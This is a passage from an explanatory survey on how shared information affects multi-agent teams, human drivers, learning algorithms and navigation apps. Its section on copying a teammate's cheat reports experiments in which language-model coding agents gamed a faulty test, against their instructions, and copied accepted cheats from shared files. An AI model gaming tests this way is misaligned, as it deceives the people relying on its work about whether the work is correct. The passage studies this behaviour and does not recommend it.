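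On planning, a single agent did better than every team, but it also had more information in one place because it remembers everything it has seen and done. In a team, each member holds only part of that knowledge and can pass on only some of it in messages. The planning result therefore doesn't by itself show that communication does harm. On all five tasks in the table, the best team with communication did better than the team whose members worked separately. Part of that advantage may come from having a coordinator check the work, so the difference doesn't measure the value of messages alone.

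Communication also used up effort that could have gone into the task. Kim and colleagues put the overhead at 58% for agents working separately, 263% for agents that exchanged messages with one another, and 515% for teams that also had a coordinator. Under a fixed limit, long exchanges leave less room for reasoning, which could make a team worse even if every message were true, timely and useful. On command-line computing tasks, agents working separately scored 1.7% above a single agent, while a team with a coordinator scored 19.2% below it. To separate the overhead of messages from their effect on decisions, researchers would have to let teams communicate without counting messages against the limit.

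Averaged over all the tasks, teams scored 0.3% below single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task. This figure is a rough guide, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on data it was not fitted to, although it picked the best structure in 87% of such cases.

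### Copying a teammate's cheat

Accurate and current information can also harm a team by showing its members something they should not copy. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents. The agents wrote programs, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

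When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared file that listed their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. A fairer comparison changes only the number of accepted cheats in the file.

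| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The file seems to have influenced the agents both by showing them how to pass the faulty test and by suggesting that the system tolerated cheating. With a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway.

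The conflict was between passing the tests and doing what the instructions asked, not between the agents, since no agent gained at a teammate's expense. The file was also up to date and took little effort to open. If all the members of a team try to pass the tests, they share a goal, but it is the wrong one, and sharing a successful cheat helps them pursue it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours without any label. One agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. About 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so one cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

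Some extra communication reduced the harm. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. Since many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, a safer system would keep rejected cheats out of the shared file and leave the chat open for warnings.

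## Does experience remove the harm? People and learning algorithms

Commuters who get the same kind of traffic report every morning can learn to use it. Practice should remove the harm if it arises only because drivers respond clumsily at first, but if the harm lies in the equilibrium they are heading for, practice will only get them there sooner. In the laboratory test of the Online Information Paradox by Wijayaratna and colleagues, the sign did more harm in the last rounds than on average, because people without it had learned to stay off the crossing. That experiment ran for only 20 rounds in each condition, and longer experiments have had more mixed results.

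### Six drivers and the last round's traffic

In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, groups of six people chose between two routes 40 times in a row. Each driver's cost was one point for every driver on the route if they took A, and two points for every driver on the route if they took B. At equilibrium, four drivers take A and two take B, and each has a cost of 4 points. This split also minimizes the average cost, which is 4 + (*n* − 4)²/2 when *n* drivers take A, so any loss comes from failing to coordinate on it.

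*Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2025) describes the three conditions. With no information, drivers saw only their own earnings after each round. The experimenters had added a random, undisclosed amount to these earnings, so drivers could not work out what the trip had cost. With full information, all six drivers in a group learned the cost of their own route and the number of drivers on each route. With partial information, only three of the six learned this. The 48 groups, 36 in China and 12 in the United States, each played 40 rounds under every condition, in varying order.

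The table shows the average cost per trip when a condition came first or second in the session.

| Condition | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 31–40 | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three informed | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| All six informed | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Compared with the uninformed groups, telling everybody raised the cost in the first ten rounds and lowered it in the last ten. Both differences were statistically significant. Over all 40 rounds, the early increase and later decrease roughly cancelled out, and the remaining difference was not significant.

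About four drivers took route A on average in every condition, so the losses came almost entirely from changes in that number between rounds. With full information, the standard deviation of the number on A fell from 1.15 in the first ten rounds to 0.82 in the last ten. Without information it hardly changed, from 1.09 to 1.05. At first, too many informed drivers reacted to the same figures. Later they learned to stay on their route when the split was right. Fully informed groups that had reached the four–two split kept it in the next round about 38% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 65% in the last ten. The uninformed groups improved only from about 42% to 46%, since they could not tell when they had reached the right split.

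People kept some of what they had learned after the information was removed. Groups that played without information at the start of the session paid 4.59 on average. Groups that played without it after 40 rounds with three of the six members informed and 40 with all six informed paid an average of 4.38.

Noussair and Qiao also simulated drivers who became more likely to choose a route the higher its past payoffs had been. Information was of little use to the drivers if they responded too weakly to those payoffs, and they kept overshooting if they responded too strongly. Overshooting was the bigger risk when more drivers were informed. In the models that best fitted the real players, people rely on a small sample of past trips, typically two or three.

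In the partly informed groups, the informed drivers' average cost was no lower than the others' at first, but in the last ten rounds it was 4.37, against 4.48 for the uninformed. In the last part of the session, players could choose whether to be informed, at a price that was sometimes negative. Nobody was informed in 17 of the 48 groups, and everybody was informed in 12. The average cost did not differ significantly between the two sets.

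### Learning the way to a worse equilibrium

Practice increased the harm on the 18-driver network with the bridge, where the equilibrium leaves drivers worse off than they would be without the bridge. Rapoport and colleagues found that paid volunteers moved towards the equilibrium routes as they gained experience, even though their earnings fell sharply. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reports that an average of 14.82 of the 18 people used the bridge over the 40 rounds. With that traffic, each driver pays roughly 337, compared with 300 without the bridge.

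These people were learning to serve their own interests, so experience could not remove the loss caused by ignoring the delay to others. But the experiment varied the roads rather than the information, so it doesn't show whether the harm from a report would last.

Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, varied both the network and the feedback players received. Ten groups of 18 students each played 60 rounds on a network with four routes and two extra links, then 60 rounds with the extra links removed. In half the groups, players saw everybody's route choices and payoffs after each round. In the others, players saw only the number of people on their own route and their own payoff. The equilibrium cost is 240 with the extra links and 190 without them, and 190 is also the lowest possible average cost once the links are removed.

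| Network and feedback | Average cost, rounds 1–10 | Average cost, rounds 51–60 | All 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With links, everybody's results | 227.5 | 235.6 | 233.4 |
| With links, own route only | 223.0 | 234.6 | 227.1 |
| Without links, everybody's results | 200.9 | 199.4 | 199.0 |
| Without links, own route only | 199.1 | 194.8 | 196.5 |

With the links in place, costs rose with practice under both kinds of feedback. Players who saw everybody's results approached the bad equilibrium sooner. The harm from the extra information was temporary in this case, but only because the less informed players were doing almost as badly by the last ten rounds.

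Without the links, the gap grew from 1.8 to 4.6 in favour of the players who saw less. Wider feedback might have been expected to help eventually, because the equilibrium is then also the optimum, as in the six-driver game. One possible reason for the result is that the players who saw less still knew exactly how crowded their own route was, unlike the uninformed drivers in Noussair and Qiao's experiment. A little feedback may be enough to learn from, and more may mainly encourage switching. The groups were also three times as large and had twice as many routes to choose from. But each condition had only five groups, and the tests behind the reported payoff differences treat rounds or players from the same group as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

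Individuals can switch routes often even when traffic is steady on average. In one typical group, one player kept the same route for all 60 rounds on each network, while four others switched routes in almost every round.

In *Route vs. Segment*, live congestion reports made no lasting difference to traffic. Ten groups of 18 people travelled 50 times through a network with eight routes. Everyone saw the full traffic pattern after each round, and half the groups also received reports at every junction during the trip. Traffic in both conditions quickly came close to the same equilibrium, although more than 3.3 billion assignments of people to routes would produce it and the players could not communicate. Players without live reports switched more often, but their extra switches cancelled out. The roads stayed the same from round to round, so live reports added little once people knew the usual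 pattern.

### What low regret guarantees

Theorists often judge a learning method by its regret. For an agent who has made *T* trips, this is

regret = (total cost paid) − (total cost of the best single route, chosen with hindsight).

An agent has low regret if this gap, divided by the number of trips, shrinks towards zero. Tim Roughgarden showed that the usual bounds on the price of anarchy in congestion games also hold for agents with low regret, even if traffic never settles. With linear delays, their average cost is therefore at most the same 4/3 times the optimum, or 2.5 times the optimum when there are few agents.

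The guarantee does not remove the harm from conflicting interests. If all 18 drivers cross the bridge every day, none has any regret, because an old route would have taken each of them longer. Yet all would be better off if the bridge were closed.

A widely used method with low regret is the multiplicative weights update. An agent keeps a probability for each road. After each trip, it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number ε, between 0 and 1, is the step size. When a very large number of agents follow the rule on two roads with costs c₁ and c₂, the share *x* on the first road changes to

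x_new = x(1 − ε)^c₁ / [x(1 − ε)^c₁ + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^c₂].

The slower road loses traffic, and loses more when the difference in travel time is larger. To guarantee low regret, agents must reduce the step size ε over time. A fixed step size is simpler and lets agents keep adjusting to changed conditions, but it can make them overshoot.

### When learners overshoot

Suppose the travel time in minutes on each of two roads equals the units of traffic on it. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. Agents use a step size of 0.1, and 60% of them start on the first road. The table shows the share on that road in later periods.

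| Period | 20 units of traffic | 60 units of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 49.6% | 29.8% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 5.8% |

With 20 units, the roads initially take 12 and 8 minutes, and about the right amount of traffic switches roads in response to the 4-minute difference. With 60 units, they take 36 and 24 minutes. The imbalance is the same in percentage terms, but the agents respond to the 12-minute difference, and far too many switch.

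Near the even split, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − *k*, where *k* = (N/2)·ln(1/(1 − ε)), N is the amount of traffic and ε is the step size. This is the two-link model from the discussion of old data, except that *k* now rises in proportion to traffic. The traffic settles only if *k* is below 2, which means fewer than about 38 units of traffic with a step size of 0.1, or about 398 with a step size of 0.01.

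With 60 units, the traffic ends up alternating between about 94% and 6% on the first road. The average trip takes 53.5 minutes, compared with 30 under an even split. Yet each road carries half the traffic on average, so the average flows match a perfect equilibrium. An agent who ignored the data and always used the same road would average 30 minutes. The learners therefore have a regret of 23.5 minutes per trip, and the guarantee for low-regret agents doesn't apply to them.

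Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved that such a limit exists for every fixed step size, however small. On two roads with an even equilibrium split, higher demand produces a cycle of two periods from almost any starting point, and as demand grows the average travel time approaches twice the optimum. If the equilibrium split is uneven, enough demand leads to chaos. Traffic can then follow cycles of every length, and from some starting points it never settles into a cycle. Two paths from such starting points repeatedly come very close together and then separate. Even so, the flow on each road, averaged over time, converges exactly to its equilibrium value. Chotibut and colleagues extended the results to networks with more routes, to delays that rise more steeply with traffic, and to agents who learn at different rates.

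Reducing the step size over time does not always solve the problem. With many agents, traffic may behave chaotically for a very long time before the steps are small enough, and if the number of agents grows slowly in the meantime, traffic may never stabilize.

These results assume that all agents update at once and respond to the difference in travel time in minutes. If they responded to the difference as a fraction of total trip time, extra traffic on these two roads would not strengthen the response, and demand alone could not make them exceed the limit. In Noussair and Qiao's experiment, the six drivers' swings shrank instead of growing, so a fixed rule with a fixed step describes human learning poorly. The rule better describes software that nobody has retuned since traffic was lighter.

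Overshooting can happen with only two agents. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, studied two agents choosing between two roads, where the delay on each road is half the number of agents on it. With a step size very close to 1 (1 − e⁻¹⁰), agents who both start with a 60% chance of taking the first road end up alternating between about an 86% and a 14% chance of taking it. They then choose the same road about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin. Each agent tries to reduce its own delay, but both make the same correction at once and cancel each other's gains. When the two roads have different delay functions, the agents' probabilities can change chaotically.

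Agents can avoid this by multiplying each probability by 1 − εc instead of (1 − ε)ᶜ. With this change, the same two agents reach almost exactly 50% after one round. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that this linear version converges to an equilibrium in every congestion game, with any number of agents and any fixed step sizes that keep the multiplier positive. To keep it positive, ε must be less than 1 divided by the highest possible cost, so heavier traffic still requires smaller steps. The usual regret guarantees apply equally to both versions, even though the exponential version can cycle forever in games where the linear one converges.

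Convergence helps only as much as the equilibrium allows. On the network with the bridge, the linear version would lead the drivers onto it.

### Language-model drivers

Goodyear, Guo and Johari repeated the 18-driver experiment with agents built on GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. The agents played 40 rounds on each network. A language model has no memory between calls, so at the start of every round each agent received a written record of the earlier ones. The experimenters varied this record in three ways and tested all eight combinations. The record was either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a short summary. It gave either the agent's payoff in each round or its regret, defined here as how much higher the payoff would have been on that round's best route. It listed either the agent's own choices or how many agents had taken each route.

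Without the bridge, an even split is best, but the emptier route carried on average only about 15% of the agents when they had full transcripts and about 40% when they had summaries. The average cost per agent is 340 with a split of 3 and 15, and 304 with a split of 7 and 11, which is close to the optimum of 300. One sample record in the paper shows the herding: 13 agents took one route in the first round, 17 took the other in the second, and 14 were on the first route in the third.

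The next table shows the average number of agents who crossed the bridge when it was open. (The paper's list of treatments reverses two of its labels, but its definitions and sample prompts agree, and the table follows those.)

| Record given to each agent | Everybody's choices | Own choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, payoffs | 4.74 | 8.25 |
| Full transcript, regrets | 9.90 | 17.52 |
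| Summary, payoffs | 10.88 | 15.90 |
| Summary, regrets | 17.36 | 17.71 |

In every comparison, more agents crossed when they had a summary instead of a transcript, and when they saw only their own choices. The crossing figures were 14.82 for people and 13.87 for simulated agents using multiplicative weights. A shorter record made it easier for agents to work out that crossing gave them a higher payoff, and payoffs were generally lower with summaries than with transcripts. Summaries therefore cut costs on the network without the bridge, where the equilibrium is the best outcome, and generally raised them on the network with the bridge.

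Agents who saw only their own choices also changed route less often on both networks. Goodyear and colleagues informally read the agents' written reasoning to see why. Agents who saw everybody's choices tried to predict what the others would do next, but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion and followed the crowd. Agents with full transcripts often considered only the most recent round. Responding strongly to old data in this way makes traffic swing.

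Some information did help these agents serve their own interests. They came closer to equilibrium with the bridge when they were shown their regret, which is how much they lost by not choosing the best route. A payoff alone does not show this. A summary mainly leaves out repetition and the agent's earlier reasoning, so part of its effect probably comes from how GPT-4o handled long text. Goodyear and colleagues suggest repeating the test with newer models designed for step-by-step reasoning, which might handle a full record better.

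### Self-driving cars that learn routes

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers who chose each day between a short route and a longer one that had priority where the two met. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if everybody takes the short route and 65.9 seconds if everybody takes the long one. In either case, no driver gains by switching alone.

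After the human drivers had settled into one of these patterns, Psarou and colleagues replaced some of them with self-driving cars that learned their routes. A single learning car quickly found the best route. When ten cars learned at once, five of the seven algorithms tested had still not settled after thousands of simulated days. The other two, IPPO and MAPPO, settled only after long training. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as three to five learning cars.

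The table shows the average trip time in seconds for all 22 vehicles after training.

| Learning method | Start: all on short route | Start: all on long route |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| The other five | 67.0–71.8 | 68.5–71.3 |
| MAPPO, humans also adapt | 72.3 | 67.4 |
| IPPO, humans also adapt | 70.1 | 67.4 |

Every car does best when they all take the short route, so a conflict of interest can't explain why the five algorithms failed to return to it. Each car was learning which route was quicker while the other nine were still experimenting, so what it learned one day could be wrong the next. The cars saw how many earlier departures had taken each route, but the study did not compare them with cars that lacked this information. It therefore tests simultaneous adaptation and does not isolate the effect of information.

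When everybody started on the short route, the remaining human drivers averaged 66 to 72 seconds per trip with the five failing algorithms. When everybody started on the long route, the humans averaged about 61 seconds with these algorithms, slightly less than the 62.5 seconds with the two that settled. Learning cars that left the long route made more room for the humans who stayed on it, and most of the loss fell on the learning cars.

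The better starting point became unstable when human drivers could also switch routes, with a probability of 10%. As both the humans and the algorithms adapted, traffic drifted from the short route to the long one, even with MAPPO and IPPO. This was the worse of the two equilibria, with an average trip of over 70 seconds.

Operators could avoid disrupting real traffic by training the cars in a simulator first. Psarou and colleagues doubt that this is possible yet, because existing simulators do not reproduce human route choice well enough. Their figures also warrant some caution, because they report an average of 39.5 seconds for one centrally trained version, which is quicker than the pattern they call optimal.

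A larger simulation gave a milder result. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers on the street network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with three routes for each trip. After 1,000 simulated days, learning cars replaced 377 of the human drivers. The cars trained for 3,000 days while the humans' habits stayed fixed, and then both groups learned for another 2,000 days. The table shows how travel times had changed by the end for three of the six goals tested.

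| What each car tries to minimise | Cars | Human drivers | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own travel time | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
| Its own and everybody's, equally | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Everybody's average only | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |

Selfish cars took the best routes and pushed some human drivers onto worse ones, but total travel time still fell slightly. The simulated humans choose routes partly at random, so some of that reduction may come from replacing a third of them with more consistent drivers.

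Cars that tried to minimise everybody's travel time made traffic worse. This fits Wolpert and Tumer's point that an agent scored only on the group's total performance can hardly detect the effect of its own choices. Cars that gave equal weight to their own time and everybody's did about as well as cars that considered only their own time, probably because half of their reward still depended directly on the route they chose.

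## Does the harm occur on real roads?

Drivers on real roads delay one another by a measurable amount. *Evaluating Alternative Strategies for Traffic Reduction in Los Angeles* estimates this delay using crashes that block one highway and divert drivers to another. Because the extra traffic is unrelated to conditions on the second highway, it is the likely cause of any slowdown there. Using more than 19,000 real commutes, the paper estimates that one more trip at peak times lowers speed by 0.22% on average. The best toll would be 33 cents a mile at those times, or $3.30 for a ten-mile commute, and can fall to zero at quiet times.

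So drivers on ordinary highways do have conflicting interests. Whether traffic information makes the result worse is harder to test, because almost any driver can now get that information.

### Google's trial in ten cities

A navigation app normally looks for the best route for each trip separately. Google tested a different approach on real drivers in ten large US cities and published the results in *Nature Cities* in 2026. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the trial for Google Research in *The power of collaboration*.

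The researchers picked about 100 road segments in each city with a history of bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. They then changed Google Maps to add a penalty to these segments when it compared routes. If a trip would have used one of them, the app now favoured another route that took about as long on similar kinds of road, if there was one. The change altered the recommended route for under 2% of the trips Google observed.

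For six months, each city alternated between days with the altered routing and days with the usual routing, which engineers call a switchback design. If Google had instead altered the routes of a random half of its users, and the rerouting saved a minute for everyone who passed a bottleneck, both halves would have saved that minute and a comparison between them would have shown no difference. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* that switching the whole population back and forth helps to account for this kind of interference.

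Some evidence suggests that the switchback design works. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) reports an experiment on two comparable internet links, which provided a benchmark for other designs. A simulated switchback came close to the benchmark result. In a week when nothing differed between the links, switchback designs found no effects, while simple before-and-after comparisons falsely found effects in most of the measures.

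Traffic varies a lot from day to day, so the Google researchers used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect for each city and hour partly from data on the others. Suppose the average effect across cities is 2%, and true effects typically differ from it by 1 percentage point. One city's own data give an estimate of 6%, with a typical error of 2 points. The model gives that estimate a weight of 1²/(1² + 2²), or one-fifth, and the average the rest, which puts the city's effect at 2.8%. If the city's data were more precise, its own estimate would get more weight.

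| Outcome on days with altered routing | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | +0.5% |

The estimated gains for all affected segments were less certain than those for the targeted segments, but still positive. The affected segments include the roads that took the diverted traffic, so the gain at the bottlenecks did not come only from shifting delay to other streets. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which took only a little more traffic.

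These effects are small. A 0.35% rise in speed shortens a half-hour drive by about six seconds. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes a report by the news site SFGate, gives a 0.7% cut in travel times and a rise of about 4.6% in speeds on the targeted highways in Los Angeles. Google estimates a potential saving of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year. The SFGate report gives about 1,000 tons, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles.

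But the intervention was small too. On Pigou's roads, moving 20 of the 1,000 drivers off the narrow road would save 19.6 driver-minutes, compared with 250 at the optimum. So a trial that moves 2% of trips can't show how much a planner could save.

The trial is good evidence that finding the best route for each trip separately misses possible gains. It fits the view that conflicting interests do harm, because the change worked like a hidden toll on the busiest segments. But the change would also have reduced any crowding caused by the app sending many drivers down the same road, and the published results don't separate the two causes.

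The trial also didn't compare drivers who had traffic information with drivers who didn't. Google Maps gave directions both on days with the altered routing and on days without it, and traffic might have been slower still in a city with no live traffic data. The altered routing used Google's information differently, but there is no sign that it used less. It still needed good data, since the app had to know which alternative routes took about as long.

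Alternating by day is also limited because it mostly captures the immediate response. If roads stay quicker for months, more people may decide to drive. Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley engineer who worked on the trial, told SFGate that "you cannot be too successful" for this reason, and that the researchers kept the changes marginal.

### The argument over consent

Smith (2026) put the main complaint in a headline on RedState, a conservative news site: *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, Google declined to comment on whether it had told the rerouted drivers or the city authorities.

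Part of the disagreement is about how much time drivers lost. The RedState summary refers to "slower routes", while Google refers to routes with similar travel times. A similar time could still be a minute or two longer, and Arora and Kreidieh give no average for the diverted drivers. Roepel points out in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* (2026) that users could still choose among the routes on the screen.

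That freedom is worth less to a driver who believes the app has ranked the routes solely for their benefit. In the theory of selective disclosure, private advice is justified because drivers know the rule behind it, and it isn't clear that drivers in this trial did. Google could have announced that its recommendations would take other traffic into account on some days, without saying which. That would have let users choose whether to keep using the app, although some might have left and weakened the trial.

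People who don't use Google Maps couldn't opt out either, even though any diverted traffic passed them too. On average they probably gained. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) take a stricter view of such trials in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*. They say large experiments on the road would need drivers' explicit consent, and give this as one reason for using simulations instead.

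### Evidence that live traffic information saves time

*Going the wrong way?*, a Butler Eagle report on the side effects of navigation apps, also credits the apps with saving time for millions of motorists.

The most detailed estimate here comes from Salt Lake City. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated the city's traffic on a day in December 2020, using Google users' location histories and counts from road sensors. In the baseline, vehicles followed routes that drivers had taken. For each hour, the researchers then randomly picked as many vehicles as there were requests for Google Maps directions, and gave each vehicle the quickest route according to traffic data up to ten minutes old.

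Travel time for these vehicles fell by 6.5% on average, and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. Those that took a different route saved 12.5% of their time, which implies that about half were already on the best route. Google's ten-city trial shortened travel times by 0.7%. The 6.5% and 0.7% figures measure different things, but they suggest that a driver gains much more from having live directions than from Google's small adjustment to them.

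The true benefit could be larger, because the pandemic had made traffic light, the simulated drivers couldn't change route mid-trip, and some baseline drivers may already have been using an app. But the result covers only the vehicles that received directions. Arora and colleagues don't report whether trips became faster or slower for everyone else, who kept their old routes, so the study can't show the effect on total travel time. The result also comes from a simulation, though a carefully checked one. Its peak-time trip durations were typically about 25% off the real ones, although errors that affect both scenarios equally would partly cancel out.

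The study also tested only one level of use. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reports that most early research found that informed drivers benefited greatly when few others had the information. It is harder to say what happens when most drivers have it.

### When most drivers follow an app

Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who followed these routes from 0% to 100%. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors.

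At low adoption, traffic used slightly more of the road network than it did without the apps. Somewhere between 25% and 50% adoption, depending on the city and the service, this reversed, and vehicles began to crowd onto fewer roads. The table shows the results in heavy traffic. The major roads in the table make up only about 6% of each network.

| City | Drop in number of road segments used, full adoption | Share of emissions on major roads, no adoption → full | Adoption with lowest emissions |
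|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% → 36% | 70–80% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% → 26% | 60–100%, depending on service |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% → 34% | 20–70%, depending on service |

Beyond the adoption level with the lowest emissions, the benefit shrank but usually remained. In Milan, emissions with Google Maps and TomTom kept falling until full adoption, when they were 19–22% lower than without the apps. The harm was clearest in Rome, where emissions eventually rose above the level without apps by 9.1% for Bing Maps, 4.6% for Mapbox, 2.2% for Google Maps and 0.5% for TomTom's fastest-route setting. The apps sent Rome's drivers to major roads that were already busy, whereas they sent Florence's drivers to a major road with spare capacity.

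TomTom's eco-routing followed much the same pattern, although it takes fuel use into account. A route that saves fuel for one car may not save any once thousands of cars are on it.

Crowding onto fewer roads was not harmful in itself. When Cornacchia and colleagues tested a simple grid where all cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer roads. When they added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, the quickest routes met in the middle of the grid and emissions stopped falling.

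The simulations don't test live information. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the routes reflected typical traffic, and the simulated apps never reacted to the jams they caused. Drivers without an app also spread out partly by assumption, because the program multiplied the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing their route. Other ranges gave consistent results. The harm at high adoption is therefore best read as the result of giving many people the same good advice.

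Live data might relieve the crowding by steering later drivers away from full roads, or it might lead them to crowd onto the same roads. Cornacchia and colleagues expect the feedback between apps and drivers to make the concentration worse. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) describes the opposite pattern in the 2010s, when apps with real-time data spread congestion through the network. Both can be true if apps favour major roads in ordinary traffic and side streets when the major roads are jammed.

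Partial adoption also worked best in a simulation in which drivers did adapt. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) found that traffic flowed better when 30–60% of drivers followed dynamic routing. It used an epidemic model, in which congestion spreads and clears much as a disease does. At 40% adoption, congestion spread least relative to how fast it cleared.

Real travel times give some support to the idea that spreading traffic out helps. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, scored trips in 56 cities from 0 to 10 by how many reasonably quick routes they offered and how little those routes overlapped. They used TomTom data to find the 5% of trips that slowed down most at peak times, relative to their distance. About 12.5% of trips with scores near 0 were in this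 group, compared with 2.2% of trips with scores near 10. In normal traffic the score made no difference. City centres have both low scores and busy streets, so having few alternatives may not be the whole cause.

### Drivers with the app and drivers without it

The average can also hide a shift of delay from one group to another. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2020) models 1,000 commuters on a version of Pigou's two roads. One road always takes 1 unit of time. The other takes (*x*/*f*)⁴ units when *x* commuters use it, so it is quicker until *x* reaches its capacity *f*.

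Commuters without the app learn about a road only by driving on it. The app pools its users' travel times, combines the latest figures with older ones, and gives all its users the resulting estimates for both roads. Each morning, all commuters tend to choose the road they think is quicker, and a higher *β* makes this tendency stronger. If a commuter thinks one road takes 0.5 units of time and the other takes 1, they choose the quicker one 68% of the time at *β* = 1.5 and 90% of the time at *β* = 4.5.

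With 700 app users and a quick-road capacity of 700, the two groups behaved alike at *β* = 1.5 but differently when *β* was above about 2. App users then took up most of the quick road because they found out sooner than the others that it had room. The others found it full and settled on the slow road. When the app had fewer users than the quick road could carry, its users saved time by making everyone else's trips longer.

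When the app had many more users, it could harm them. If they all abandoned the quick road after a jam, nobody was there to report that it had cleared, so the app kept showing the old delay. Eventually one or two users tried the road by chance, the app reported that it was clear, and a crowd arrived. In one simulation, the app had 3.5 times as many users as the road's capacity, and about 70% of them switched on the same day. By the model's formula, that crowd alone would make the trip 36 times as long as on the other road. The users then avoided the road again, and the cycle repeated every few hundred days. Stale information and herding caused this harm, in addition to the usual conflict of interest.

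In this model, the app never improved average travel time and often made it worse. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the equilibrium time on these roads is 1 unit for everybody, so drivers who respond perfectly to information gain nothing as a group. Without the app, drivers' erratic choices left a little space on the quick road, which kept the average down. The model also has no crashes or bad weather, and avoiding those is the main benefit of a live traffic report. Storch and colleagues expect similar effects in larger networks, but a fair test would need to include days with such disruptions.

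### A town beside a highway

Leonia, New Jersey, is a small town next to congested highways. In *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues report that navigation apps repeatedly sent highway drivers through the town's narrow streets in 2017, and residents could not get out of their driveways. In October 2024, drivers in an Italian mountain area followed Google Maps off a highway and jammed the local villages. Fremont, California, put up signs to discourage diverted traffic.

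Such a case can look like a success on average. If 10,000 highway drivers each save two minutes and 3,000 residents each lose five, the region gains 5,000 minutes, but the residents are worse off and may get nothing in return. Google's trial reduced this risk by moving drivers only between similar kinds of road, but a citywide speed figure would not show whether the change had left one neighbourhood worse off.

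### The missing experiment

In the 2018 Route Fifty article, Bayen called the overall effect of navigation apps an open problem. The trial he later worked on addressed a different question. To determine the overall effect, researchers would have to vary the share of drivers with live traffic data across a whole city, from none to all, and measure everyone's travel time.

The share of vehicles that reroute is easy to vary in a simulator. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) varies it in steps of ten percentage points. Its simulator can run a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area in three minutes, with half the vehicles rerouting as they go.

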